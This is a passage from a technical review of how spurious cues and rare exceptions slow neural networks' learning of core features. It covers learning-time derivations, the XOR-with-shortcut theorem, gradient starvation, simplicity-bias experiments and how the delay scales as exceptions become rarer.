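Squared loss gives the same factor. The best output based on the cue is ρ times the cue. The residual is 1 − ρ = 2ε on majority examples and 1 + ρ = 2λ on minority examples, so the weighted total is 4λε. Without the correlation, this total would be 1. The factor also equals 1 − ρ², the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe derived learning times from this kind of reasoning in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023). They studied networks with several input streams, such as sound and video, which often rely on one stream and ignore the others. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units. Its output is linear in its inputs, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient on each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layers. If all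 the weights start small, the pathway from an input stream contributes almost nothing to the output for a long time and then grows quickly. Because of this delay, a deep linear network can serve as a solvable model of a network that needs time to construct a feature.

Let one pathway receive the core feature and the other a cue that is B times as large, with two layers in each. If Bρ is above 1, the network learns the cue first. For inputs of this kind, the formula of Zhang, Latham and Saxe becomes

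T_core / T_cue = 1 + (Bρ − 1)/(1 − ρ²)

where each T is the time at which that pathway stops being negligible. At first, the weights in the cue's pathway grow exponentially at rate Bρ and those in the core pathway at rate 1. Once the network has fitted the cue, the core input's correlation with the remaining error is only 1 − ρ², and the core pathway continues at that slower rate. For B = 2, the ratio is 2.7 at λ = 0.9, 25 at λ = 0.99 and 250 at λ = 0.999.

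The formula compares learning the core feature with learning the cue, whereas T(ε) compares learning the core feature with learning the same feature in data without the correlation. Measured by T(ε), the delays for B = 2 are smaller, at about 1.7, 13 and 125, because the core pathway has already completed about half of its exponential growth by the time the network learns the cue, and only the second half is slow. With a very large cue, the slow period starts almost immediately and the delay approaches the full 1/(4λε). Qiu and colleagues make the same point about simpler cues, which lower the core gradient earlier. An easier cue can thus lengthen the delay, but in this model only up to 1/(4λε).

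The learning times also depend on the starting weights and the depth of the network. With two layers per pathway, both times are proportional to ln(1/u), where u is the size of the starting weights. Reducing u from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles both times without changing their ratio. Zhang, Latham and Saxe show that the network uses only one input for longer when the pathways join at a deeper layer, because the pathways then share fewer layers. Learning the cue enlarges the weights in the shared layers, which speeds up learning in the core pathway.

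A three-layer network with u = 0.01 illustrates the size of this effect (the calculation is not from the paper). If all three layers are separate, the wait between learning the cue and learning the core feature is about 100·(1 − 1/(Bρ))/(1 − ρ²). If the pathways share the last layer, the 100 falls to about 6 for B = 2 and a strong correlation, which shortens the wait by more than a factor of ten, but the division by 1 − ρ² remains. Both weights grow together from the beginning, with no separate wait, only if the inputs meet in the first layer. Even then, separating the two nearly identical inputs takes a time proportional to 1/ε, as in the linear model.

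### Can larger steps make up for smaller gradients?

Taking steps 25 times as large may compensate for a gradient that is 25 times too small, depending on how noisy the gradient is. The noise arises because SGD estimates the gradient from a random batch. The following calculation does not come from either paper.

The noise from a single example is roughly proportional to the square root of the average squared residual. Under logistic loss, with the cue at its best output, that average is

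λ·ε² + ε·λ² = λε

because λ + ε = 1. Without the correlation, it is ¼. The variance of the gradient therefore falls to 4λε of its original value, the same factor as for the average gradient. But the size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so it falls only to √(4λε). At λ = 0.99, the signal is 25 times weaker and the noise only 5 times weaker. The signal-to-noise ratio of each example has dropped by a factor of 5, and since averaging over N examples improves that ratio by √N, the network needs 25 times as many examples to determine the direction of the core feature equally well. In general the number of examples needed grows as 1/(4λε). Squared loss gives the same result.

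Adam rescales gradients by dividing each weight's update by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient, which is mostly noise when batches are small. At λ = 0.99, this size is 5 times smaller than without the correlation. Dividing by it restores the noise to full strength but leaves the average movement toward the core feature 5 times slower. When batches are so large that noise is negligible, Adam can cancel the whole 25-fold weakening of the gradient, but keeping the noise as low relative to the gradient as it was without the correlation takes batches 25 times as large. Rescaling can therefore substantially reduce the number of updates needed, but not the number of examples if noise was already the limit.

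The earlier finding in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam learned better core representations than SGD is consistent with this calculation. It is weak evidence, though, because the optimizers differ in other ways and the finding is about representation quality, not how learning time grows with ε.

### Does the network learn the cue first, and separately?

Qiu and colleagues analyse the slowdown by assuming that one part of the network already gives the best output for the cue and that the rest gives an output near zero. They do not prove that ordinary training reaches this state. Their proof that a network learns the cue first covers a simplified procedure, which trains the hidden layer for one step and then only the output layer.

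The cue's output can take a long time to reach its best value, because the majority residuals shrink along the way. For a single cue weight under logistic loss, getting within 1 of ln(λ/ε) takes about 49 time units at λ = 0.99 and 464 at λ = 0.999 (again calculated here), so the time is nearly proportional to 1/ε. Until then, the core gradient is stronger than the formula predicts. At λ = 0.99, a cue output of 2 instead of 4.6 slows the core feature by a factor of 4, not 25. The factor 4λε is therefore a good approximation only if the core feature takes much longer to learn than the cue even without a correlation. For example, a core feature that would take 100 time units to learn on its own takes about 2,500 at λ = 0.99, and the first 49 are a small part of that. Squared loss avoids the problem, because the cue's weight then approaches ρ at a rate that does not depend on ε.

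A network can also learn parts of the cue and the core feature at the same time. Besides parities, Qiu and colleagues tested *staircase* functions, which take the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each term builds on the one before, and networks learn the terms in order. The learning of cue and core feature overlapped when the cue had degree 7, the core feature had degree 14 and λ was 0.9. The early terms of such a core feature should escape much of the slowdown, but the network has to learn the later ones after the cue has become strong. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data than parities, so for images the factor is probably a rough upper estimate rather than a prediction.

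LaBonte and Muthukumar study a core feature that is XOR, the parity of two bits, and a cue that is a single bit. Their equation for the cue's growth has the same equilibrium, ln(λ/ε), although they train both layers together. In their simulations with a constant minority fraction, however, the cue's weights rose to a peak and then declined instead of settling at once. An output above the equilibrium weakens the core gradient further, but by less than a factor of two, because the residuals of minority examples are already close to 1 and stay there.

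There is fairly good evidence from small networks that separate parts of the network learn the cue and the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues tracked individual hidden units, almost all the units that had learned the cue kept their large weights on the cue bits, while other units gradually developed large weights on the core bits. In image networks, they fitted one new output layer to the core feature and another to the cue, and found that very few hidden units had large weights in both. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in simulations with ten hidden units. Neither paper proves that this division must occur, and Qiu and colleagues expect a proof to be difficult.

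They do prove part of what would keep the units separate. If a unit's weight on each cue bit is larger than all its core weights combined, the cue bits alone determine whether the unit is active. Under their assumption that the rest of the network responds equally strongly to every input, the gradient on that unit's core weights is then exactly zero. The unit therefore can't learn the core feature, and a small network may have too few other units to learn it. The factor 4λε does not include this loss of capacity.

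Sharing units can also help, for the same reason that shared layers help in deep linear networks. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single hidden unit, the cue and the core feature share an output weight. The cue enlarges this weight, and the core feature then grows at a rate of 2λε·ln(λ/ε). Going from λ = 0.99 to λ = 0.999 lowers this rate by a factor of 6.6, compared with 10 for a rate of 4λε, so the delay in this model grows slightly more slowly than 1/ε.

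## A two-layer network followed from start to finish

The factor 4λε applies to a network that has learned the cue and almost nothing about the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that ordinary training produces such a network when exceptions are rare enough. They start from random weights, train both layers together, and track every hidden unit until roughly when a network would have learned the core feature without the cue. For more common exceptions, they give a simplified calculation of when the core feature catches up with the cue.

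### XOR with a shortcut

Each input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two bits, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The cue is the third bit, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − ε of the examples. The remaining d − 3 bits are random and irrelevant.

The network has p hidden ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input bits, replaces negative sums with 0, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. The network's output is the average over all units. At the start, each unit's input weights form a random vector of length θ, and a is +θ or −θ with equal probability. Training uses fresh batches and logistic loss. (LaBonte and Muthukumar double the loss, which only rescales time.)

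The parts of a unit's input weights that matter most are its cue weight, of size s, and its core weight, of size w, which points in the direction that helps with XOR. For a unit with positive a, that direction separates the two patterns in which the core bits differ. The smallest perfect classifier has four units, one for each combination of the core bits, and none of them uses the cue.

### The cue's head start

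About half of the units begin with a cue weight whose sign is opposite to that of a. Such a unit pushes the output the wrong way when the cue bit activates it, so training shrinks its cue weight to zero and then flips its sign. This takes at most about √(log d / d)/η updates, where η is the learning rate, because the starting cue weights are only about θ/√d in size. The output weights keep their signs throughout.

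Once the signs match, each update increases the cue weight by about

η·(½ − ε)·(s + θ)

The factor ½ − ε is half of ρ, as in the earlier calculations of the cue's first updates. The s in the last factor makes the growth exponential because a larger cue weight enlarges the output weight, which strengthens the gradient on the cue weight. The θ appears because the output weight already has size θ when the cue weight is still tiny. After a time of order log log d / η, the cue weight outweighs the rest of the unit's weights, and the sign of the output matches the cue bit on almost every input.

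The core weight also grows exponentially during this phase, but its θ term is smaller by a factor of about √d. Neither core bit is correlated with the label on its own, so a unit can get better at XOR only by building on the small core weight it happens to start with. At this stage the cue is ahead of the core feature but does not slow the core feature's growth.

### Two recurrences for the rest of training

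The last phase takes up most of the training time. Let γ̄ be the average margin on majority examples, which is proportional to the average squared cue weight. The margin on minority examples is then about −γ̄, since the output depends almost entirely on the cue. Write ψ(m) for 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the probability that the model assigns to the right label at margin m. The two weights change per update by

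cue: η·s·(1 − ε − ψ(γ̄))

core: at most about η·e^(−γ̄)·s²·w + η·θ/(√d·log d)

The bracket in the first line can be written as (1 − ε)·(1 − ψ(γ̄)) − ε·ψ(γ̄). The first term is the pull of the majority examples on the cue weight, and the second is the opposing pull of the minority examples. Each pull equals the group's share times its residual. While γ̄ is near 0, the bracket is about ½ − ε and the cue weight grows exponentially. When γ̄ is large and ε is negligible, the bracket is about e^(−γ̄), so the cue weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The cue weight therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

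In the second line, e^(−γ̄) is roughly the residual of a majority example. The factor s² comes from the output weight, which is almost equal to s by this point. The last term bounds the noise from a finite batch.

The cue also suppresses the core feature by controlling when a unit is active. Early in training, a unit's core weight gets its gradient from examples on which the unit is close enough to its threshold for the core bits to determine whether it switches on. Once the cue weight dominates, the cue bit almost always determines this instead, and the probability that the core bits affect it falls faster than any power of 1/d.

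The proof limits the growth of the core weight w by using the fact that the same factor e^(−γ̄) slows both weights. Each update multiplies w by about 1 + η·e^(−γ̄)·s² and increases s² by roughly η·e^(−γ̄)·s². The total growth in ln w is therefore at most a constant times the total growth in s². Since s² only reaches the order of log log d in this phase, w grows by a factor of at most some power of log d, which is far too little to make up for its small initial value of θ/√d.

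### What the theorem says, and up to when

Theorem 3.2 has five conditions, all of them stated for large d:

- The learning rate is far below 1/log³ d, though not smaller than every power of 1/d.
- The number of hidden units is far above log⁵ d and at most some power of d.
- The starting size θ is far below a certain power of 1/log d.
- Each batch has far more than d·log⁶ d/θ² examples.
- The minority fraction ε is far below 1/log d.

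With probability tending to 1, majority accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy is at most d^(−C), for a large constant C. This holds after about (log d)/η updates if θ is as small as a power of 1/d, and after about (log d)/(η·log log d) updates if θ is only as small as a power of 1/log d.

Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a network of this kind learns XOR without a cue in about log d/η updates. With the cue, the network instead gets nearly every exception wrong at about the time it would have solved the task. The comparison is inexact. With the very small θ, the number of updates agrees, but the batches must be much larger than Glasgow's. With the larger θ, the batch size is comparable, but the theorem for training with the cue stops short of Glasgow's time by a factor of log log d. Constant factors are unknown in both cases.

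The theorem bounds what happens only up to the stated time, which doesn't depend on ε, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the core feature later. It gives a lower bound on T(ε) of order log d/η for every sufficiently small ε, but doesn't determine how T(ε) grows as ε shrinks further.

The condition on ε explains why. LaBonte and Muthukumar need it only in the last phase, to guarantee that the cue weight is still growing when γ̄ reaches the order of log log d and the proof stops. At that point e^(−γ̄) is around 1/log d, so if ε is far below 1/log d, the pull of the exceptions is still too weak to have had any real effect.

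The condition on ε is less extreme than it sounds, because log d grows slowly. At d = 1,000, 1/log d is about 0.14, and an ε of 0.01 stays below 1/log d until d exceeds 10⁴³. The other conditions are much further from practice. Taken literally and without constants, they require more than 2,000 hidden units and batches of over nine billion examples for d = 100 and θ = 0.01. The paper's simulations use as few as ten units and batches of 5,000, so they illustrate the phases without satisfying the theorem's conditions.

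### When the exceptions stop the cue

Now hold ε constant while training continues. The cue weight stops growing when ψ(γ̄) = 1 − ε, which means

γ̄ = γ* = log((1 − ε)/ε)

This is the calibrated output ln(λ/ε) from the previous section.

LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the cue weight overshoots this level and then shrinks, which gives the core feature room to grow. But part (i) of their Lemma 5.1 proves that in their simplified model, with small steps, a quantity that follows the cue recurrence alone approaches its fixed point without passing it. The cue's decline in their simulations must therefore come from something the recurrence leaves out. The cause is probably the growing core feature, since their appendix shows that it pushes the cue below its equilibrium. If so, the cue shrinks because the network is already learning XOR, and its decline doesn't enable that learning to begin.

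### The crossing time

The simplified model has a single unit with cue weight s, core weight w and an output weight equal to s. Its margin is s(s + w) on majority examples and s(w − s) on minority examples. Let τ be the number of updates times the learning rate. The weights then follow

ds/dτ = s·[(1 − ε)·r_maj − ε·r_min]

dw/dτ = s²·w·[(1 − ε)·r_maj + ε·r_min]

where r_maj and r_min are the residuals of majority and minority examples. The minus sign in the first bracket becomes a plus in the second because both groups push toward the core feature.

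Suppose the cue has reached its equilibrium, so that s² = γ*, and w is still tiny. The second bracket is then the total residual from the previous section, 2ε(1 − ε). The core weight grows exponentially from its starting value w₀ at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε)·γ*

It catches up with the cue weight √γ* after

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀) / R

The minority margin s(w − s) crosses zero at τ*, so this is also when the unit starts to classify exceptions correctly.

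For w₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, γ* is 4.6, √γ* is 2.14 and R is 0.091. The core weight has to grow by a factor of 214, which takes ln(214)/R = 5.37/0.091 = 59 time units. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε. Its fifth column comes from solving the two equations numerically, which the paper doesn't do.

| ε | γ* | R | Crossing time τ* | Crossing time with feedback | Slowdown 1/(4λε) |
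|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.396 | 13 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 | 78 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0138 | 404 | 550 | 250 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, 404 time units are about 8,100 updates. In the three rows, each tenfold reduction in w₀ adds 6, 25 and 167 time units to the wait, respectively.

Reducing the share of exceptions ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies τ* by 4.7, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies τ* by 6.8. A further reduction to 0.0001 would multiply it by 7.7. τ* grows more slowly than 1/ε because R contains γ*, which rises like log(1/ε). γ* comes from the output weight, which is larger when the cue is stronger. The rest of R is the weakening of the gradient that Qiu and colleagues found.

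The formula isn't reliable for weak correlations. It gives 21 time units at ε = 0.4 and 11 at ε = 0.2, which wrongly implies that a less reliable cue delays the core feature more. The error arises because the model makes the output weight depend only on the cue weight, so a unit with a weak cue has a small output weight and hardly learns anything. In the real network, the output weight grows with all of the unit's input weights. The formula therefore can't provide the no-correlation baseline needed to calculate a slowdown factor.

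### How much of this is proved

The lemma follows from its assumptions, but several of those assumptions are doubtful.

The simplified model's weakest assumption is that the core weight grows as fast as the upper bound in the theorem's proof allows. This is probably wrong for a ReLU unit dominated by its cue, because the gradient on its core weight cancels, as in the parity task of Qiu and colleagues. For a unit with positive a, the gradient cancels because the patterns (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are equally common and push the core weight in opposite directions. A unit that relies entirely on the cue may therefore never cross over.

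The paper's simulations, in which different units learned the cue and XOR, support this view. If separate units learn XOR, they don't start with a large output weight from the cue, and the factor γ* drops out of the rate. The rate is then 4λε, and the delay grows as 1/ε. The slightly slower growth in the simplified model is therefore the least certain part of its prediction, although over the range from 0.1 to 0.001 the difference is only a factor of about three.

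The lemma also neglects the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this changes the crossing time only by a bounded amount, which is true for a fixed ε as w₀ shrinks. But the amount depends on ε. In the numerical solution, it is about 3 time units at ε = 0.1, 19 at 0.01 and 150 at 0.001, so it grows with τ* and adds between a quarter and a little over a third to it. The overall conclusion about scaling still holds.

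Starting from the equilibrium is another shortcut. The paper estimates that the cue takes time of order log(1/θ) to reach it. That estimate uses the cue's fast early growth rate and leaves out the final approach, which is much slower. Near the equilibrium, the remaining gap closes at exactly the rate R at which the core weight grows. The core weight has to grow by a factor of about 200, which leaves time for the cue to settle, but the two processes overlap.

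No one has proved a crossing time for the full network at constant ε. The existing proof requires all majority examples to have nearly the same margin and all minority examples to have nearly the opposite one, which no longer holds in simulations with larger ε. LaBonte and Muthukumar propose studying the limit of infinitely many hidden units, where one can follow the distribution of weights instead of individual units, but they expect the adaptation to be difficult.

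Their results also cover only two-layer networks, Boolean inputs, large batches of fresh data, and one cue competing with one core feature. Extending them to Gaussian inputs, deeper networks or repeated data would need new techniques.

### Other models and architectures

A bilinear model gives a cleaner answer under squared loss. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, the weight on the core feature is a product of two trained numbers, as in a two-layer linear network, and the core input has a small size A. The other inputs are irrelevant noise, which the model fits quickly. The core feature's contribution θ_c then follows a logistic curve,

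dθ_c/dτ = 2A·q·θ_c·(1 − θ_c)

where q is the share of the label's variance that the fast inputs leave unexplained. The paper does not include a cue, but its equations allow one. If a cue with correlation ρ replaces the noise, q becomes 1 − ρ², or 4λε. The time to reach any given θ_c is then proportional to 1/(λε), with the feedback included. There is no extra logarithm, because cue and core have separate weights and squared loss keeps the cue's output bounded.

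Irrelevant inputs can hinder learning more than they do in this model or in the XOR theorem, where huge batches keep the weights on irrelevant bits small. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on a task with a simple cue, many irrelevant inputs and labels that depend on products of two hidden signs. The relevant pair of signs varied between examples, and the rarest pair applied to 10% of them. On those examples, accuracy was about 56% with Adam or SGD with momentum, and 68% with Muon, a newer optimizer that balances its updates across directions. When Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, accuracy rose to between 84% and 89% for all three optimizers. They didn't vary the cue's agreement with the label, so the experiment gives no scaling law, but it shows that a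 cue may be only part of the reason a network is slow to learn a product of two inputs.

The same fixed point seems to appear in transformers. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of five integers. The label was the parity of the sum, and the cue was the parity of the largest integer. If a model relies only on the cue and its gradients have cancelled, the gradient from minority examples should be λ/ε times as large as that from majority examples, which is 1, 2.3 and 9 times at λ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The measured ratios for transformers with one layer and one attention head were 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8. At λ = 0.9 the two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, so the minority and majority examples balanced each other. None of the 30 training runs at that setting learned the parity of the sum within 15,000 passes through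 the data.

Two-layer transformers showed the opposite pattern. With two attention heads, none of 30 runs learned the sum at λ = 0.5, but 43% did at λ = 0.7 and 77% at λ = 0.9. Chou and Hoang attribute this to the large gradients from minority examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because at the fixed point those examples are rarer by the same factor that their gradients are larger. Learning the cue may also teach the network to recognize odd and even numbers, which it needs for the sum. A cue that shares components with the core feature could then speed up learning at moderate agreement, much as a shared output weight does in the simplified XOR model. The experiment stops at ε = 0.1, where even the full factor 4λε slows learning by less than three times, so it doesn't show whether this benefit would still outweigh the effect of much weaker gradients at ε = 0.01 or below.

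## Complete agreement: when no example contradicts the cue

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the animal's shape then give the same answer on every photograph, so both rules fit the training labels equally well. At ε = 0, a network can still learn the core feature, but only because of its starting weights, its architecture, or the gradient it receives from majority examples before it has fitted them.

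### The linear model without exceptions

In the two-input linear model, the minority margin changes at a rate proportional to ε, so at ε = 0 it keeps its starting value throughout training. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and the output for a cow on sand is always 0. If the core weight starts 0.1 above the cue's, the minority margin stays at 0.1, and the classifier gets every exception right only because of its starting weights.

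A larger cue reduces the classifier's margin on minority examples relative to its margin on majority examples. If the cue is B times as large as the core feature, the minority margin is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²) times the majority margin, or −0.6 times for B = 2. Under logistic loss the majority margin grows without limit, so when B > 1 the classifier assigns ever higher probability to the wrong label on minority examples.

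The core weight still grows. Under exponential loss with B = 1, it reaches 1 after 3.2 time units, although the classifier never learns to classify exceptions correctly. Under squared loss, it stops growing at one half because the cue supplies the other half of the output.

### What the majority examples can still teach

Majority examples give some help to a network that has to construct its core feature, until their residuals shrink to near zero. In a simple model of this, the core feature appears once the average residual, summed over training time, reaches a fixed total. In this model, the core feature contributes nothing to the output before then, which is roughly true for a parity. Let T₀ be the time the core feature takes to appear without the correlation. The calculations below are new and use a cue with B = 1.

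Under squared loss, the residual stays at 1 without the correlation, so the total residual needed over training to learn the core feature is T₀. With a perfect cue, the residual shrinks as exp(−t), and its total over unlimited training is only 1. The network therefore never learns the core feature if learning it without the cue takes more than one time unit (T₀ > 1).

Under logistic loss, the residual without the correlation is ½ and the required total is T₀/2. With a perfect cue, the cue's weight s satisfies s + exp(s) = 1 + t, and the sum of the residuals up to time t is equal to s. This sum has no upper limit, but it grows only like ln t. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same logarithmic limit on the output of a network with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions about the data. The core feature then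 appears at

T = exp(T₀/2) + T₀/2 − 1

A core feature that takes 10 time units to learn on its own takes about 152 with a perfect cue. One that takes 20 on its own takes about 22,000, and one that takes 100 takes about 5 × 10²¹. The learning time under logistic loss is therefore finite, but if the core feature is much harder to learn than the cue, no one could train for long enough to learn it.

Even then, the network may not classify exceptions correctly. In a deep linear network with a separate two-layer pathway for each feature and B = 2, the core feature's contribution grows only as the square root of the cue's. If the two contributions start equal, the core feature's never overtakes the cue's.

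### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues called this loss of gradient *gradient starvation*. In their model, every example of a class contains one feature, and a share q also contains a second. Let α and β be the weights on the two features, z the shared output weight, and r(m) the logistic residual at margin m. Then

dα/dt = q·z·r(z(α + β)) + (1 − q)·z·r(zα)

dβ/dt = q·z·r(z(α + β))

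As α grows, the residual in the second equation shrinks, so β grows more slowly. If q = 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only the common feature, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%. At q = 1, both features are always present and the two equations are identical, so any starvation has to come from a difference in size or difficulty rather than frequency.

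To test the idea on images, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat. A standard network then classified 100% of the altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of the originals.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. Let r_i be the residual of example i, κ the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and K_ij the similarity of examples i and j as the network measures it, with its sign reversed if their labels differ. In this notation the paper's main equation is

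dr_i/dt = η·[ln((1 − r_i)/r_i) − (1/κ)·Σ_j K_ij·r_j]

The logarithm is the margin corresponding to the residual r_i, and the sum is the margin the weights produce. Training converges when the two are equal. If many examples share a strong feature, the sum is large for all of them and their residuals fall together, which leaves less gradient for any weaker feature they also contain.

The paper proves that, for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem describes the end of training with weight decay, so it gives no learning time. It also treats features as independent directions of variation in the data. A core feature and a cue that take the same two values on every example would be a single feature under this definition, so the theorem needs features whose strength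 varies between examples.

The main experiment used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. At first, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made the classes separable by a straight line with a margin of 0.1, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. The shift had, in effect, removed the last exceptions to a simple rule. Longer training, Adam, dropout, weight decay and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary.

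A penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops the residuals from vanishing, did bring it back. This is good evidence that vanishing residuals were the cause. But the penalty works only because some points lie closer to the boundary than others. If the cue were equally strong in every example, the network could reach the best penalized output on all of them with the cue alone, and the loss and the penalty would cancel exactly, leaving no gradient for the core feature.

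### Experiments with two perfect features

Two papers from 2020 tested networks on data in which an easy and a hard feature both predict the label perfectly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built inputs with 50 coordinates. A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four boundaries to separate them. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced some coordinates' values with those from other examples and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

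Replacing the easy coordinate lowered the score to 0.5, while replacing all the hard ones left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network trained on 249 hard coordinates and one easy one. Without the easy coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the hard ones, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

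They repeated the test with images that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. Combining several networks trained independently from different random starting weights didn't help on their datasets, because each network still relied on the easy feature.

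Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the easy coordinate are large and those on the hard coordinate are still close to their starting size. The easy weights give a margin just below 1, so almost no gradient remains to increase the hard weights later.

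These tests looked only at outputs. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used linear probes to test which properties could be decoded from inside the networks. Their images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and in some datasets two of these properties each determined the label. When those two were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained networks and shape much less so. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. The property that was easier to decode after training was always the one that had been easier to decode before it, so the architecture largely determined which property the network favoured.

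The losing property was often still partly decodable, but in some layers it was harder to decode than before training. So a probe that finds the core feature at ε = 0 shows that the network learned it only if the probe does better than it would on an untrained network.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue. With complete agreement, accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0%. A probe could still recover the core feature well when it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. At 99% agreement, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three core features, including the vehicles.

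More recent work suggests that a network can learn information about the core feature even at ε = 0. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the digit-and-vehicle images in successive rounds while constraining the leading directions of their weights. Probes of the middle layers recovered the vehicle much better in late rounds than in early ones.

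The architecture also matters because, with no exceptions in the data, its built-in biases may determine which feature a network learns. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research in which ReLU networks with random weights favoured simple functions before any training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 design by Teney and colleagues with activation functions that favour complex functions, and 2026 work that found an extreme bias towards simplicity in transformers.

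### Does the delay diverge or level off?

The model based on summed residuals also works when exceptions are present. Under logistic loss, the core feature appears when ρ·s + 2λε·t reaches T₀/2. The first term comes from fitting the cue and soon stops growing, while the second keeps growing as long as there are exceptions. The table gives the resulting learning times.

| Time without the correlation, T₀ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0 |
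|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 64 | 128 | 152 |
| 20 | 46 | 281 | 1,660 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 268 | 2,300 | 21,600 | 5 × 10²¹ |

In the first row, the delay has nearly levelled off at ε = 0.001, but in the last row it grows almost exactly as 1/ε and would keep doing so at values of ε far smaller than a realistic dataset would allow. A plateau with an easy core feature therefore doesn't imply that an experiment with a harder one would reach a plateau.

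**Learning that begins before the cue is fitted.** Under squared loss, the early gradient saves one unit of T₀, but the learning time is still proportional to 1/ε, at about (T₀ − 1)/(4ε) for small ε. This divergence disappears only if the core feature is learned before the cue has used up the residuals. Under logistic loss, the residuals never quite run out, so the learning time in this model always has an upper bound, but that bound grows exponentially with T₀.

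The simplified XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar has a similar ceiling on the crossing time. Their formula for this time diverges as ε goes to 0, but it doesn't apply at ε = 0 because it assumes that the cue has reached its equilibrium, which doesn't exist there. Solving their equations directly gives a core weight of w₀·exp(s²/2) when the cue weight is s. For w₀ = 0.01, the core weight catches up with the cue weight after more than 80 million time units, compared with 550 at ε = 0.001. The ceiling depends on the doubtful assumption that the two features share a hidden unit.

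**Features already present from pretraining.** If a probe can read the core feature from the first epoch, the time to learn its representation is zero for every ε. The output layer is a linear model that still has to learn to use the feature, so the time to reach a given minority margin usually still grows as 1/ε. Pretraining removes this divergence too if it makes the core feature larger than the cue. With B = ½, the minority margin is 0.6 times the majority margin even at ε = 0, and under exponential loss it reaches 1 after 3.4 time units. Results on real images seem to lie in between. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds images, none of which contradicted the cue, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with a plain grey background.

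A cue can be weak because it is small or because it is missing from some examples. A small cue only takes longer to fit, which gives the model more time to learn the core feature first. Halving the cue's size lowers the logistic ceiling for T₀ = 20 from 22,000 time units to 55, but under squared loss the learning time for the same feature still diverges.

The divergence does disappear if the cue is missing from a fixed share δ of examples. Those examples keep their full residual until the network learns the core feature, so they provide the training signal that contradicting examples otherwise would, and the slowdown can never exceed 1/δ. For example, if 2% of the photographs had a blank background, the slowdown could not exceed 50, however rare the contradictions became.

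In their compression theory, Kasetty and colleagues found that an ideal learner switches to the complex feature at a smaller dataset size when the cue is noisier. Suppose the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue. The cue leaves about 0.081 bits per label unexplained at λ = 0.99 and 0.011 at λ = 0.999, so the learner should switch after about 12,400 and 87,700 examples, respectively. A perfect cue leaves nothing unexplained, so the theory predicts that the learner never switches.

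The limit of 1/δ also assumes fresh examples. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the easy coordinate was close to zero and uninformative in 10% of examples, so it predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while the hard coordinates always did. By the argument above, the slowdown should have been tenfold at most. But none of the six networks used the hard coordinates, and they reached only about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorized most of the examples that the cue got wrong.

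## Measured learning times in synthetic and image tasks

Online training, where every batch is new, is the cleanest test of the predicted slowdown, because a network that memorizes its exceptions stops learning from them. Qiu and colleagues ran this test on their Boolean data, training the same network at different values of λ and counting the epochs until its core correlation reached 0.95. Other experiments vary the share of exceptions in simulations, duplicated datasets and images, but most record final performance rather than learning time.

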